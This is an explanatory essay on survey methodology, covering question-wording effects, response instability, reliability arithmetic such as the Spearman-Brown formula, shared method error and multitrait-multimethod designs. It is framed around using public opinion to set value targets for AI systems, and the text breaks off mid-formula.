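# Multi-item scales and latent-variable models as a remedy for question-wording effects, and their use in AI value targets

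## What a single survey question measures and how wording changes the answer

Opinion surveys measure what a population thinks by putting the same questions to a sample of its members and counting the answers. The basic unit is the item, which is one question or statement with its exact wording and answer options. Changing a single word makes a new item, even if the subject stays the same. The percentage of respondents who choose each answer is the item's marginal. When a newspaper reports that 56% of the public supports a law, it is reporting a marginal. That figure depends on the item as well as on the public, though most readers will take it as a fact about the public alone.

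Researchers who want a steadier measure than a single question's marginal ask several items on one subject and combine the answers. They treat the underlying attitude, such as support for redistribution, as a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly and which they infer from the pattern of answers. If one respondent agrees with four out of five statements in favour of redistribution and another agrees with only one, the first probably favours it more, even if the second agreed with the one statement the first rejected.

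The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Developers train and test AI systems against a value target, a statement of the behaviour or values they want from the system, and some projects already collect public input for writing one. People who want such a target to follow public opinion have to decide whether to measure that opinion by the distribution of answers to one item or by an estimate from many items. The choice matters because a single item has two faults with different causes.

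### The same person gives different answers

Suppose a survey question on abortion offers four answers. Option 1 is that the law should never permit abortion. Option 2 permits it only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Option 3 permits it for other reasons too, but only after the need has been clearly established. Option 4 is that the choice should always be the woman's own. Researchers ask the same people this question twice, a year apart. Of those who chose option 4 the first time, nine in ten choose it again. Of those who chose option 3, only one in three do, compared with the one in four expected if they picked at random.

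With results like these, many of the people who chose option 3 would plausibly hold a view that none of the middle options describes well, and would pick a neighbouring option the second time. It would be hard to believe that two thirds of them had changed their minds about abortion within a year. Option 4 is a slogan that its supporters recognise at once. The same question can therefore measure some respondents' views well and others' poorly.

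The political scientist Philip Converse made this kind of instability famous in 1964 with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which used a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two successive interviews, and ten in twenty would have done so by answering at random. Converse estimated the figure for members of Congress at eighteen in twenty. He had no repeated interviews with them, so he inferred this from how closely their answers matched their votes.

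Gradual changes of mind could not explain the pattern. If opinions had drifted, people's 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, because less time had passed. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers equally well. Leaving aside the absurd case of people who deliberately switch sides at every interview, he could find only one mixture of two processes that fitted the data. In this "black and white" model, one group never changes its position on an issue, and everyone else answers at random.

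Converse tested the model on the item that seemed most likely to fit it, a statement that the government should leave matters like electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between the first and second interviews must be answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 0. (A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) Those who kept to one side should be a mix of people with fixed opinions and random answerers who landed on the same side twice by chance. From the proportions of each, Converse calculated an expected correlation of .47. The observed correlations were .004 for people who changed sides and .49 for people who didn't.

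The other items fitted less closely. Converse attributed the misfit to a small third group who really had changed their minds, though he conceded that no clear mathematical test could confirm this. He still concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years, and that researchers should set these people aside instead of placing them on the scale. On the power and housing item, he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had real opinions.

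Converse anticipated the objection that the questions were bad. He argued that the items posed the issues as politicians themselves disputed them, so people's trouble in answering was informative. If an item works perfectly for one group and fails completely for another, its wording alone cannot explain the failures. He also went back to the interviews to find people who had raised a particular controversy on their own. Their answers on that subject were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, the steadiest thing he measured.

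Freeder, Lenz and Turney were still trying to resolve this argument in 2019, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*. On one side they place Christopher Achen, who argued in 1975 that vague questions could by themselves produce the instability Converse saw, and that most people have stable attitudes once a statistical correction removes the error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder came to a similar view in 2008 by averaging many items. On Converse's side are John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, who argued in 1992 that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment.

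The two explanations are hard to tell apart because measurement error and randomness in opinions both make people's answers vary. Researchers tried to separate them by comparing politically knowledgeable people with everyone else, reasoning that a bad question should affect both groups about equally. Freeder and colleagues report that the results were mixed. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to build on public opinion. If Achen is right, better measurement will recover opinions that single items hide, but if Converse is right, there is little to recover for many people on many issues.

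### A wording moves the answers in one direction

The second fault shows up only when a researcher changes the question's wording. In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a sample get different wordings of the same question. Because the halves are random, any difference between their overall results beyond sampling error must come from the wording. Survey researchers call this a wording effect when both versions ask about the same subject.

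In a classic experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would "not allow" such speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them.

Refusing to allow something amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should match. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives Rugg's result as 62% who would not allow the speeches and 46% who would forbid them, probably because it counts people with no opinion in the total. By that count, a majority of Americans would not allow the speeches, but no majority would forbid them. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants, in the United States and abroad, and found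 a larger effect than Rugg's.

Rugg's respondents could all have been consistent. If he had asked each half the same question again a month later, the split of answers in each might have been the same, and a check on the stability of answers would then have missed the effect of the wording.

Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, offers two explanations for the gap. One is that "forbid" and "allow" are not exact opposites, because "forbid" is a harsh word and "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission. The other is that people without strong opinions endorse neither option, so they say no both to forbidding and to allowing. If the second is right, the wording effect comes largely from the kind of people Converse wanted to set aside.

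The largest gaps arise when a rewording changes what comes to respondents' minds. In 1985 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked whether the country was spending too little on various problems. Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* reports that 64.7% said too little was being spent on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3% said the same of "welfare". Across several surveys the gap averaged 39 points. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the welfare item might decide to cut public assistance with impunity, while a welfare administrator who saw only the other item might imagine strong support for existing programmes.

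Whether these are two wordings of one question is debatable. Smith checked how each item related to other attitudes. In 1984, opponents of more welfare spending tended to say that their own taxes were too high, while opponents of more assistance to the poor were slightly less likely to say so. The link between opposing welfare spending and objecting to one's taxes almost disappeared in 1985, which Smith treats as an outlier. He concluded that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and bureaucracy. The data did not support the common suspicion that the word is code for race, since both items were about equally related to racial attitudes. Part of the 45-point gap in 1985 may therefore be due to a change of subject, and deciding when a new wording becomes a new question is a matter of judgement.

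The size of a wording effect also depends on who is answering. In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposes all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and 65.8% said yes. Among those asked about being "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The two extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. Silber and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each culture prizes freedom. Researchers therefore cannot use a wording effect measured in one country to correct answers everywhere.

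Many rewordings have little or no effect on the answers. Frankovic calls double-digit differences the exception, and cites a 1989 experiment in which 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. In 2024 the polling company YouGov asked half of its respondents about government "welfare" and the other half the same questions about government "assistance", and found no significant difference. "Assistance" without "the poor" may lack the appeal that Smith measured. It is difficult to tell from reading two items whether they will produce different answers, so a researcher has to run the experiment to find out.

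### One policy, two majorities

Suppose a polling organisation writes two versions of a yes-or-no question about whether people support a policy. Its staff regard the wordings as equivalent and put each to a random half of a sample of 2,000 people. The first wording gets 56% support and the second gets 44%. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points, so most of the twelve-point gap must come from the wording. The single-question majority, meaning the answer that more than half of respondents give to one item in one wording, is for the policy in one half and against it in the other. An AI developer who saw only one half of the survey would write a value target with full confidence and have no way of noticing that the other half pointed the opposite way.

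The two overall percentages are not enough to determine how the gap arose. Perhaps 60% of people hold firm opinions, split evenly, and the other 40% have no opinion and are swayed by the wording, so that 65% of them say yes to the first version and 35% to the second. Support is then 30 + 26 = 56% under the first wording and 30 + 14 = 44% under the second. Or perhaps everyone holds an opinion, but 12% of people are so close to the dividing line that a slightly harsher wording changes their answer. In the first case, the people who have an opinion are evenly divided. In the second, there may well be a majority, but which side it is on depends on where a fair wording would draw the line.

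A wording effect can reverse a majority, while purely random answers only make it look smaller. If 60% of people hold opinions that split 70 to 30, and the rest choose between the two answers at random, the majority answer gets 42 + 20 = 62% of all responses, compared with 70% among people with opinions.

Averaging several items reduces random error, because random errors in different items tend to cancel, but it may not remove a bias that the items share. If the polling organisation wrote ten items in the style of its first wording, each respondent's average might be very steady from year to year and still lean towards support.

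The first steps are therefore to decide how many questions to ask, and then to choose them so that their wording errors do not all bias the results in the same direction. The next steps are to build a statistical model that turns answers into a score, test whether that score reflects stable opinions, and find a way to infer from the score what the majority thinks about a specific policy. A developer can then choose what to base an AI value target on and check an AI model against that target.

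## How many questions to ask: averaging and the error that remains

The number of questions a survey needs on one subject depends on how much of the variation in the answers is error. Psychologists worked out the arithmetic early in the twentieth century to find out how far they could trust mental test scores. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, traces their theory to three older ideas: that measurements contain errors, that errors are random quantities, and that a number can express how closely two things vary together. Survey researchers later applied the theory to attitudes.

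### The classical model

Suppose that respondents answer K items on one subject, such as government spending, and that a researcher codes each answer as a number, with higher numbers for more support. In the classical model, a respondent's answer to item j is

w_j = X + u_j

Here X is the respondent's true attitude, which is the same for every item, and u_j is the error in the answer to item j. The errors average 0 over many respondents and are unrelated to X. They are independent of one another, so someone who answers the first item too favourably is no more likely than anyone else to answer the second too favourably. For simplicity, every item has the same amount of error.

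Variance is the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of the answers to one item is therefore V(X) + V(u), where V(X) comes from real differences between people and V(u) from error. Now take each respondent's average over the K items. The K errors add up to something with variance K × V(u). Averaging divides that sum by K, and dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K². The error variance left in the average is K × V(u) / K², or V(u)/K. The true attitude contributes as much variance as before, because every answer contains the same X. For the average W, then,

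V(W) = V(X) + V(u)/K

If true differences and error contribute equally to the variance of one item, its reliability is one half. Averaging four such items cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the reliability of the average is 1/1.25, or .80. With nine items it is .90.

Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, estimates that random error makes up about half the variance in answers to questions on issues and the economy in the main American academic surveys, so one half is a realistic starting point. For party identification (whether people think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents), he estimates perhaps one seventh.

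Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured the error in a way that almost rules out real changes of mind. In their basic design, people chose between two hypothetical candidates with different characteristics, judged several similar pairs, and then saw the first pair again, word for word. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer the second time. If the two candidates are equally popular, that much switching corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2 × .23 = .54 between the first and second answers. Error would then account for 46% of the variance, close to Ansolabehere's figure of half, even though only minutes had passed and the subject was quite different.

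Better wording did not help much. Jenke and King took four questions from the 2008 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, and rewrote them to meet current standards, for example by adding missing labels to answer options and fixing a question that asked about two things at once. Two of the new versions produced slightly more switching than the originals, two produced slightly less, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Four experiments might be too few to detect a modest improvement, but a researcher who wants less random error probably has more to gain from asking more questions than from rewording the first one.

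### The Spearman–Brown formula

It is useful to be able to predict the reliability of a long scale from the reliability of one item. Write r for the reliability of a single item, V(X) / (V(X) + V(u)). The reliability of the average of K items is V(X) / (V(X) + V(u)/K). Multiplying the top and bottom of that fraction by K, and then dividing both by V(X) + V(u), gives

R = K r / (1 + (K − 1) r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Brown was studying mental tests given to London schoolchildren aged 11 and 12. He worked out the case of two tests combined, where the formula reduces to 2r / (1 + r). Combining two tests that each have a reliability of .60 gives a reliability of .75, and combining two that each have .75 gives .86.

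Spearman (1910) responded to critics in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* by defending the broader point that an estimate of the correlation between two things has little scientific value if it depends on how well somebody happened to measure them. He had published a correction for measurement error in 1904, and some eminent authorities had at first declared it mathematically wrong.

A survey designer can also run the formula backwards, to find how many items a given reliability requires:

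K = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R))

A scale made of items with a reliability of .50 needs four items to reach .80, nine to reach .90 and nineteen to reach .95. If the items have a reliability of only .30, it needs ten to reach .80 and twenty-one to reach .90. Ansolabehere's figure for party identification implies a reliability of about .86, and an issue scale would need six average items to match it.

### Correcting for error with a model

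Random error makes opinions look less stable than they are. If people's true attitudes at two interviews correlate at s, and the measure has reliability R each time, the model implies an observed correlation of s × R. Attitudes that never changed would therefore show a correlation of only .50 when measured with one average issue item, which has a reliability of .50. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by R to recover s.

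A researcher who has asked one question in two interviews can't determine its reliability because, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note, data from two points in time cannot separate real changes of attitude from random fluctuation. With three interviews, researchers can estimate it under some assumptions. Suppose the reliability is the same each time, and the true correlation between the first and third interviews is the product of the true correlations over the two shorter intervals. Multiplying the observed correlation for interviews 1 and 2 by the one for interviews 2 and 3, then dividing by the one for interviews 1 and 3, gives the reliability, because the true correlations cancel.

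Converse's panel makes it hard for this calculation to settle the argument, because the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. Suppose all three observed correlations were .40. The calculation then gives a reliability of .40 × .40 / .40 = .40 and a true correlation of .40 / .40 = 1. On this reading, the pattern that Converse took as evidence of a public answering largely at random would come from a public whose attitudes did not change at all but were measured badly.

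Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reached a similar conclusion with his own model, which attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions. He also checked whether some kinds of people understood the questions much worse than others, and found only slight differences. That favoured his explanation, since a large group without opinions should have stood out.

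Achen acknowledged that his assumptions were not strictly true, because error is not independent of the true attitude. Someone who strongly agrees with a statement can only err toward less agreement, since the scale has no higher category. To test how much this mattered, he collapsed the five answer categories to three, which should have made the problem worse, and got virtually the same results. He also considered whether a habit of agreeing with everything might make the corrected opinions look so stable. This seems unlikely, because the pairs of issues with the highest corrected correlations were on civil rights and on foreign policy, where people had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other to be consistent.

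These checks are reassuring, but the correction still depends on a model of the error. A sceptic who doubts the model's assumptions has no reason to accept the corrected figure. Asking more questions removes some of the noise directly, and researchers can observe the correlation rise as they add questions.

### What happened when researchers averaged real questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, used data from the American National Election Studies. Some of these surveys are panels, which interview the same people again after two or more years. They grouped the issue questions into broad areas, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, and combined each respondent's answers in an area into one scale score. They then compared people's scores in the two interviews.

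In both the 1990–1992 and 1992–1996 panels, the issue scales had a stability of .77. Single items had an average stability of .46, and party identification had .79. By this measure, people's general positions on issues were nearly as steady as their party loyalties.

The comparison slightly favors the issue scales, because averaging had removed most of their error while the party figure still contained its own. If a seventh of the variance in party identification is error, its corrected stability is about .79 / .86 = .92. A long issue scale has so little error left that its corrected stability is only about .8. Party identification is probably still considerably more stable, though the gap is much narrower than it appears with single items.

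Ansolabehere and colleagues also built scales of every length from one to 23 items, using different combinations of the economic questions in the 1990–1992 panel. Average stability rose from .41 with one item to .57 with four and .76 with all 23. These scales cover only economic questions, which may be why stability starts below .46. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, V(X)/V(u), at about .95, meaning that an item contains slightly more error than true variation.

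That is enough information to test the classical model. With a ratio of .95, the reliability of a scale with K items is .95K / (.95K + 1). If true attitudes have a correlation of .79 between the two interviews, the predicted stability is .79 times that reliability:

- One item: .79 × .95/1.95 = .39, against an observed .41.
- Four items: .79 × 3.80/4.80 = .63, against an observed .57.
- Twenty-three items: .79 × 21.85/22.85 = .76, which is the observed figure.

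The formula fits well at both ends and poorly in the middle. Observed stability starts slightly higher than the formula implies, then rises more slowly.

A likely reason is that items on the same subject don't all measure exactly the same thing. Someone may want the government to spend less in general but steadily want it to spend more on schools. Because this preference is stable rather than random, it makes their answers to the schools question more consistent between interviews. It also adds variance that the other items don't share, and averaging removes that variance only gradually. A steady dislike of a particular word in the question would have the same effect.

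The model can account for this if each answer also contains a third component, a lasting attitude to that item alone. With the variance of the general attitude set at 1, the model fits the three observed figures exactly if the variance is about 1.2 for the lasting item-specific part and about 2.8 for random error, and the general attitude has a correlation of .84 over the two years. The exact fit isn't evidence for this version, because three adjustable numbers can easily match three data points. Researchers could test its prediction that answers to two different economic items in the same interview have a correlation of only about .20. This version also implies that a 23-item average has a reliability of about .85 as a measure of the general attitude, rather than .96.

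The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use a scale to learn what people think about a policy. On this account, averaging economic questions discards some real opinions about schools along with the noise. Freeder and colleagues say that the result of Ansolabehere and colleagues holds "at least in broad" areas of policy. Resolving the dispute over how much of the discarded remainder was real opinion requires a different kind of evidence.

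Combining questions into a scale can also make their relationship with the vote easier to detect. Ansolabehere modeled how people voted in the 1992 and 1996 presidential elections. When he entered the economic questions one by one, alongside party and general ideology, only 9% of them had a statistically significant relationship with the vote in 1992, and 15% in 1996. Since about 5% would pass that test by chance, a researcher could have concluded that economic opinions hardly affected the vote. When he replaced the questions with a single economic scale, its coefficient was about four times its standard error in 1992 and nearly six times in 1996. The moral issues scale gave similar results.

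Some of this contrast has nothing to do with measurement error. Related questions in one model explain much of the same variation in votes, so each gets a small coefficient even if they matter a good deal together. The models with separate questions fitted the votes slightly better overall, as models with many more variables usually do. The scales are better for finding out whether economic opinion matters, but the results don't show that they contain more information than the separate answers.

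Ansolabehere also found that people with little education, when scored on averages of several items, were as consistent across issues as highly educated people scored on single items. This shows that measurement error can affect measured consistency as much as education does. It doesn't show that the two groups are equally consistent, because only the less educated group's scores were averaged.

### When another question stops being worth it

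Each added question removes less error than the previous one. The reliability and predicted stability in the table below come from the simple model, with the ratio of .95 and the true correlation of .79. The interview time assumes 15 seconds per question, about as long as respondents took on the standard candidate question in Jenke and King's surveys.

| Items | Interview time | Reliability | Predicted stability |
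|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | .49 | .39 |
| 2 | 30 seconds | .66 | .52 |
| 4 | 1 minute | .79 | .63 |
| 8 | 2 minutes | .88 | .70 |
| 16 | 4 minutes | .94 | .74 |
| 32 | 8 minutes | .97 | .77 |

The second question adds .13 to the stability, while questions 17 through 32 together add only about .02. The observed curve is flatter at the start, so questions 5 through 10 probably add more than the table suggests. If the three-component version is right, eight questions would give a stability of about .66 instead of .70, and there would be more to gain from adding questions. For a survey that covers one or two subjects, about eight to twelve questions on each seems sensible. That is too many for a survey that covers twenty subjects, since even ten questions on each would take 50 minutes.

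A further question can even make the average worse. Ansolabehere notes that this may happen if the new item has a lot of error compared with the existing items, and the condition follows from the model. Suppose the K existing items have an average error variance of V and the new one has v. The error variance of the average is V/K before the addition and (K × V + v) / (K + 1)² after it. The second is smaller than the first only if

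v < (2 + 1/K) × V

A second item therefore helps as long as it has less than three times the error of the first. On a long scale, a new item helps if it has less than about twice the average error. This is a lenient standard. If four items each have a reliability of .49, a fifth improves the average as long as its reliability is above about .30. The rule assumes every item gets the same weight. A model that gives noisy items less weight can make some use of even a poor item.

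Bad items are easy to write, though. Jenke and King compared 11 common survey questions by asking each one twice. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question that asked them to imagine a seven-point scale running from tougher environmental regulation of business to less regulation. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 23% for a choice between two candidates, because seven options give people more ways to differ from their earlier answer, and many of the changes may have been small. Still, a designer who reaches the required number of items by adding complicated ones will gain less than the formula predicts.

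Long questionnaires also reduce the attention that respondents give to each question. People who spent about two seconds on Jenke and King's candidate question were no more consistent than a coin toss. Inconsistency fell quickly with more time and levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. Jenke and King then tested whether time itself was responsible by randomly assigning time limits, and inconsistency fell from about 50% with two seconds to 26% with six. In their other surveys, 26% of people said their thoughts had wandered during the previous screen. Mind-wandering is more common in long and repetitive tasks, such as answering a battery of twenty similar statements. A tired respondent may therefore answer the twentieth item with much more error than the first, whereas the classical model treats the error as equal.

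Jenke and King recommend a much smaller step, which is to ask the most important question twice in the same survey. This gives a direct estimate of that question's random error. Brown's two-test formula then gives the reliability of the average of the two answers, which would be .70 for a question with a reliability of .54. Repeating a question does not reduce its wording bias, however.

### The case for a single question

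Some researchers think the preference for long scales has gone too far. In *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes* (2018), Lawrence Ang and Martin Eisend pooled the results of advertising studies and concluded that single questions were a valid way to measure attitudes to advertisements and brands. In *Single Item Measures in Psychological Science* (2022), Mark Allen, Dragos Iliescu and Samuel Greiff argued that psychologists should stop treating single items as inferior by default, and that one item can be enough when what is being measured is narrow and clear to respondents.

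These arguments don't contradict the Spearman–Brown formula. If one item already has a reliability of .86, as party identification appears to, adding three more raises reliability only to .96, and few purposes justify the extra time. People can also easily report whether they like an advertisement they have just seen. Most policy questions are harder to answer, and issue items with a reliability near .50 benefit much more from added questions. The advertising results are therefore a poor guide to how many questions a survey should ask about taxation, but they are a reason to check an item's reliability before writing more like it.

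A second argument for single questions applies when the aim is to describe a population. In the classical model, random errors in the answers to a single item cancel across a large sample, so the item's mean equals the mean true attitude, apart from sampling error and any bias in the wording. Additional questions therefore contribute much less to an estimate of the public's average position than to a study of where each person stands, how attitudes relate to each other, or whether they last.

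Estimating the size of a majority falls somewhere in between. Suppose true attitudes follow a bell curve whose centre is a quarter of a standard deviation on the favourable side of the dividing line, so that 60% of people are in favour. Error moves some answers across the line in both directions, but more cross from the larger side, so the majority looks smaller than it is. With one item of reliability .49, about 57% of answers would be favourable, three points too few. With four items the figure is 59%, and with 23 it is 60%.

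This affects how a survey should spend a fixed budget. An organisation that can pay for 4,000 answers could ask 1,000 people four questions each or 4,000 people one question each. If the true attitude and the error each have a variance of 1, the sampling variance of the estimated mean is 1.25/1,000 in the first design and 2/4,000 in the second, which is 2.5 times smaller. New respondents usually cost more than extra questions, so the second design's advantage would be smaller in practice or could disappear.

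The second design can also use several wordings. The organisation could write four wordings of the question and give each to a random 1,000 people, so that the estimate averages over all four while each person answers only one question. But the organisation couldn't give individuals a reliable score. It also couldn't tell whether the four questions measured the same attitude, because that requires the same people to answer several of them.

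## Choosing questions whose wording errors do not add up

The classical model assumes that the errors in different answers are independent, but they often aren't. Ten items about public spending may all use the word "welfare", or all offer the same five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A shared feature like this will probably affect a respondent's first and tenth answers in the same way, so the designer has to deal with this kind of error when choosing the questions.

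### The arithmetic of a shared error

The classical model needs one more term. A respondent's answer to item j is now

w_j = X + s + u_j

X is still the true attitude, and u_j is still the separate error in answer j. The new term s is an error that affects all of the respondent's answers equally. For example, someone who tends to agree with any statement would have a high s.

Suppose V(X) is 1, V(s) is 0.2 and V(u) is 0.8. True differences between people then make up half the variance of a single item, as in the earlier examples. The variance of the average of K items is

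V(W) = 1 + 0.2 + 0.8/K

Only the separate error shrinks, because every answer contains the same s, just as it contains the same X.

| Items | Separate error | Shared error | True share of variance | Reliability calculated from the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | .60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 71% | .86 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 78% | .94 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 83% | .99 |

However many items the survey adds, the true attitude cannot account for more than 1/1.2, or 83%, of the variance.

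The last column shows what a researcher would calculate without knowing about s. Any two items have a correlation of 1.2/2 = .60, from which the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .94 for ten items, but the true figure is .78. Correlations between the items cannot separate s from X, because both make a person's answers resemble one another. Interviewing the same people again may not reveal the problem, since people's answering habits can last as long as their opinions.

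Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser point out in *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* that shared error accounts for a growing proportion of a scale's variance as items are added. In this example, the proportion rises from 10% with one item to 16% with ten.

So far s has varied from person to person. A wording can also push everyone the same way, which does more damage to an estimate of a majority. Suppose that 48% of people support a policy and that each of ten items has a favourable wording that raises support by six points. The items would average 54%, and adding ten more of the same kind would not change that. The correlations between the items would not reveal the error, because they depend only on how people differ from the average. If six of the items raised support by six points and the other four lowered it by six, the average would be 49.2%. This average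 would correctly show that less than half of people support the policy, although six of the ten items would each show a majority in favour.

Choosing items whose errors differ reduces the shared error. Suppose the survey spreads its ten items over five formats, two in each, and each format has an independent error with a variance of 0.2. The shared error falls to 0.2/5 = 0.04, and the true share of the variance rises from 78% to 89%. Even five items, one in each format, would reach 83%, which is the limit for a single format no matter how many items it has.

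Krosnick and colleagues go further and argue that two or three well-written questions can often replace a long battery (a set of items with the same answer options). The arithmetic supports them. Three items with no shared error would give a true share of 79%, slightly better than the ten in the table, even if each contained as much separate error as before. This last condition matters because Jenke and King found that rewriting questions did little to reduce random error. But it is hard to find three questions on one subject that share no error.

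### Choosing the items

The questions in a scale stand for a larger set that the survey could have asked. Item sampling treats them as a sample from that set, so the designer must first decide what belongs to it. The set might contain questions about many policies on one subject, such as pensions, housing and unemployment pay, or many wordings of a question about one policy. Averaging over wordings estimates support for that one policy, while averaging over policies describes a general attitude to public spending and may reveal little about support for pensions.

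The mix of wordings in a scale can determine its result. Smith's 1985 items on "assistance to the poor" and "welfare" gave results 45 points apart. A scale that used the two terms equally often would show 42% of Americans saying that the country spent too little, while one that used "welfare" in one item out of ten would show 60%. Neither mixture is correct in itself, so the designer has to justify the choice before seeing the answers. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* similarly points out that calling a feature of a question incidental presumes that another method could have collected the same information, which is not always obviously true.

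Once the range is clear, the designer can vary everything that isn't part of the subject. Vocabulary is the easiest to vary, so that no loaded noun appears in every item. Answer options can vary too. Krosnick and colleagues report that many respondents who face a long run of questions with the same rating scale pick a reasonable-looking point and repeat it. Different people settle on different points, so differences in their scores partly reflect habit. They advise giving the items different sets of labels and asking directly about the thing of interest ("How friendly are you?") instead of asking whether people agree with a statement about it.

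The order of the answer options is harder to vary without reducing data quality. Some respondents take the first acceptable option, so Krosnick and colleagues recommend rotating the order across respondents and controlling for the rotation in the analysis. They also cite evidence that answers are more valid when the options are in the conventional order, positive first, as in "support or oppose". Rotation therefore lets researchers measure an order effect, but it probably makes the answers somewhat noisier.

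The third thing to vary is the direction of the statements. If half favour a policy and half oppose it, a habit of agreeing cancels out of the average. Krosnick and colleagues warn that this works only if the opposing statements are as extreme as the others. "The government should do more for the poor" and "The government should end all help for the poor" are not a balanced pair, because nearly everyone would reject the second, including many people who want no increase. Statements containing "not" are also harder to answer. Even on a well-balanced scale, people who habitually agree score in the middle, where most of them probably don't belong.

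Reversed statements can also introduce an error that the negative items share. *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* examined this with part of a questionnaire on how people see themselves, which mixes positive and negative items. Models that left out wording effects overestimated how accurate the scores were. The same could easily happen with a political scale, so a designer who balances the direction of the items still has to allow for wording in the analysis.

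Many items also contain an argument. "Taxes on high incomes should rise because public services need the money" gives a reason for the policy, while "Taxes on high incomes should stay as they are because increases drive businesses abroad" gives a reason against it. If people answer from the considerations that come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argue, ten items that all mention public services will keep bringing public services to mind. A scale should therefore include arguments from both sides.

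Giving each side the same number of arguments does not guarantee a fair balance, since one side's arguments may be weaker or less familiar. A designer could ask a separate sample how convincing each argument is, then pair arguments that score about the same. Someone may also want the policy but reject the reason given for it, which makes their answer hard to interpret. It therefore seems sensible to leave the arguments out of some items and compare the results.

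These precautions don't show how much bias is left, but researchers can find out by randomising the wording. Suppose 2,000 people answer ten items, and a computer independently picks one of two versions of each item at random for each person. About 1,000 people answer each version, so the gap between the two versions of one item has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The average gap over the ten items has a margin of about 1.4 points. If one version of each item says "welfare", researchers can measure the effect of the word quite precisely and model it as a shift in the point at which people begin to agree.

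Randomising the wording of each item separately also turns what would have been a bias in everyone's score into a small random error. If one version of each item raises support by six points and the other lowers it by six, a respondent will rarely get ten items that all lean the same way. The wording will typically shift the average of their ten answers by about two points.

However, the experiment measures only how much answers differ between the two wordings, so it cannot show which wording is closer to neutral. The midpoint is unbiased only if the two wordings shift answers equally in opposite directions.

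### Separating the format from the attitude

Randomising a question's wording shows how far the average answer moves. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, proposed by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, estimates how much of the difference *between people* comes from the format of the questions. The survey measures each of several attitudes in several formats. If answers about different attitudes correlate more strongly when the questions share a format, the format is contributing to the answers.

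The table below uses invented figures from a survey that measures two attitudes, support for higher taxes on the rich and support for admitting more immigrants. The survey asks about each in two formats, a statement to agree or disagree with and a direct question.

| | Taxes, agree–disagree | Immigration, agree–disagree | Taxes, direct | Immigration, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, agree–disagree | 1 | | | |
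| Immigration, agree–disagree | .30 | 1 | | |
| Taxes, direct | .62 | .19 | 1 | |
| Immigration, direct | .19 | .62 | .24 | 1 |

The two attitudes seem to correlate at .30, .24 or .19, depending on the formats. Two measures of the same attitude correlate at .62. Without error they would correlate at 1, so the .62 reflects the error in the two formats together. The same error has weakened the .19 by the same proportion, so the true correlation between the attitudes is .19/.62, or about .30.

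If we next assume that the direct questions share no format error, their correlation of .24 is the true .30 multiplied by the share of their variance that comes from the attitudes, so that share is .24/.30 = .80. This share multiplied by the corresponding share for the agree–disagree items equals .62², so the agree–disagree share is .62²/.80 = .48.

If only the attitudes linked the two agree–disagree items, their correlation would be .48 × .30 = .14. In the table it is .30. The extra .16 is variance the items share because of their format, so the answers to an agree–disagree item consist of 48% attitude, 16% format and 36% random error. The observed correlation matches the true one only because the format happens to add about as much as random error takes away.

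Frank Andrews applied the design to survey questions in 1984, and the sociologist Willem Saris and his colleagues developed it further. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, use a model with two steps:

Y = hT + e

T = vF + mM

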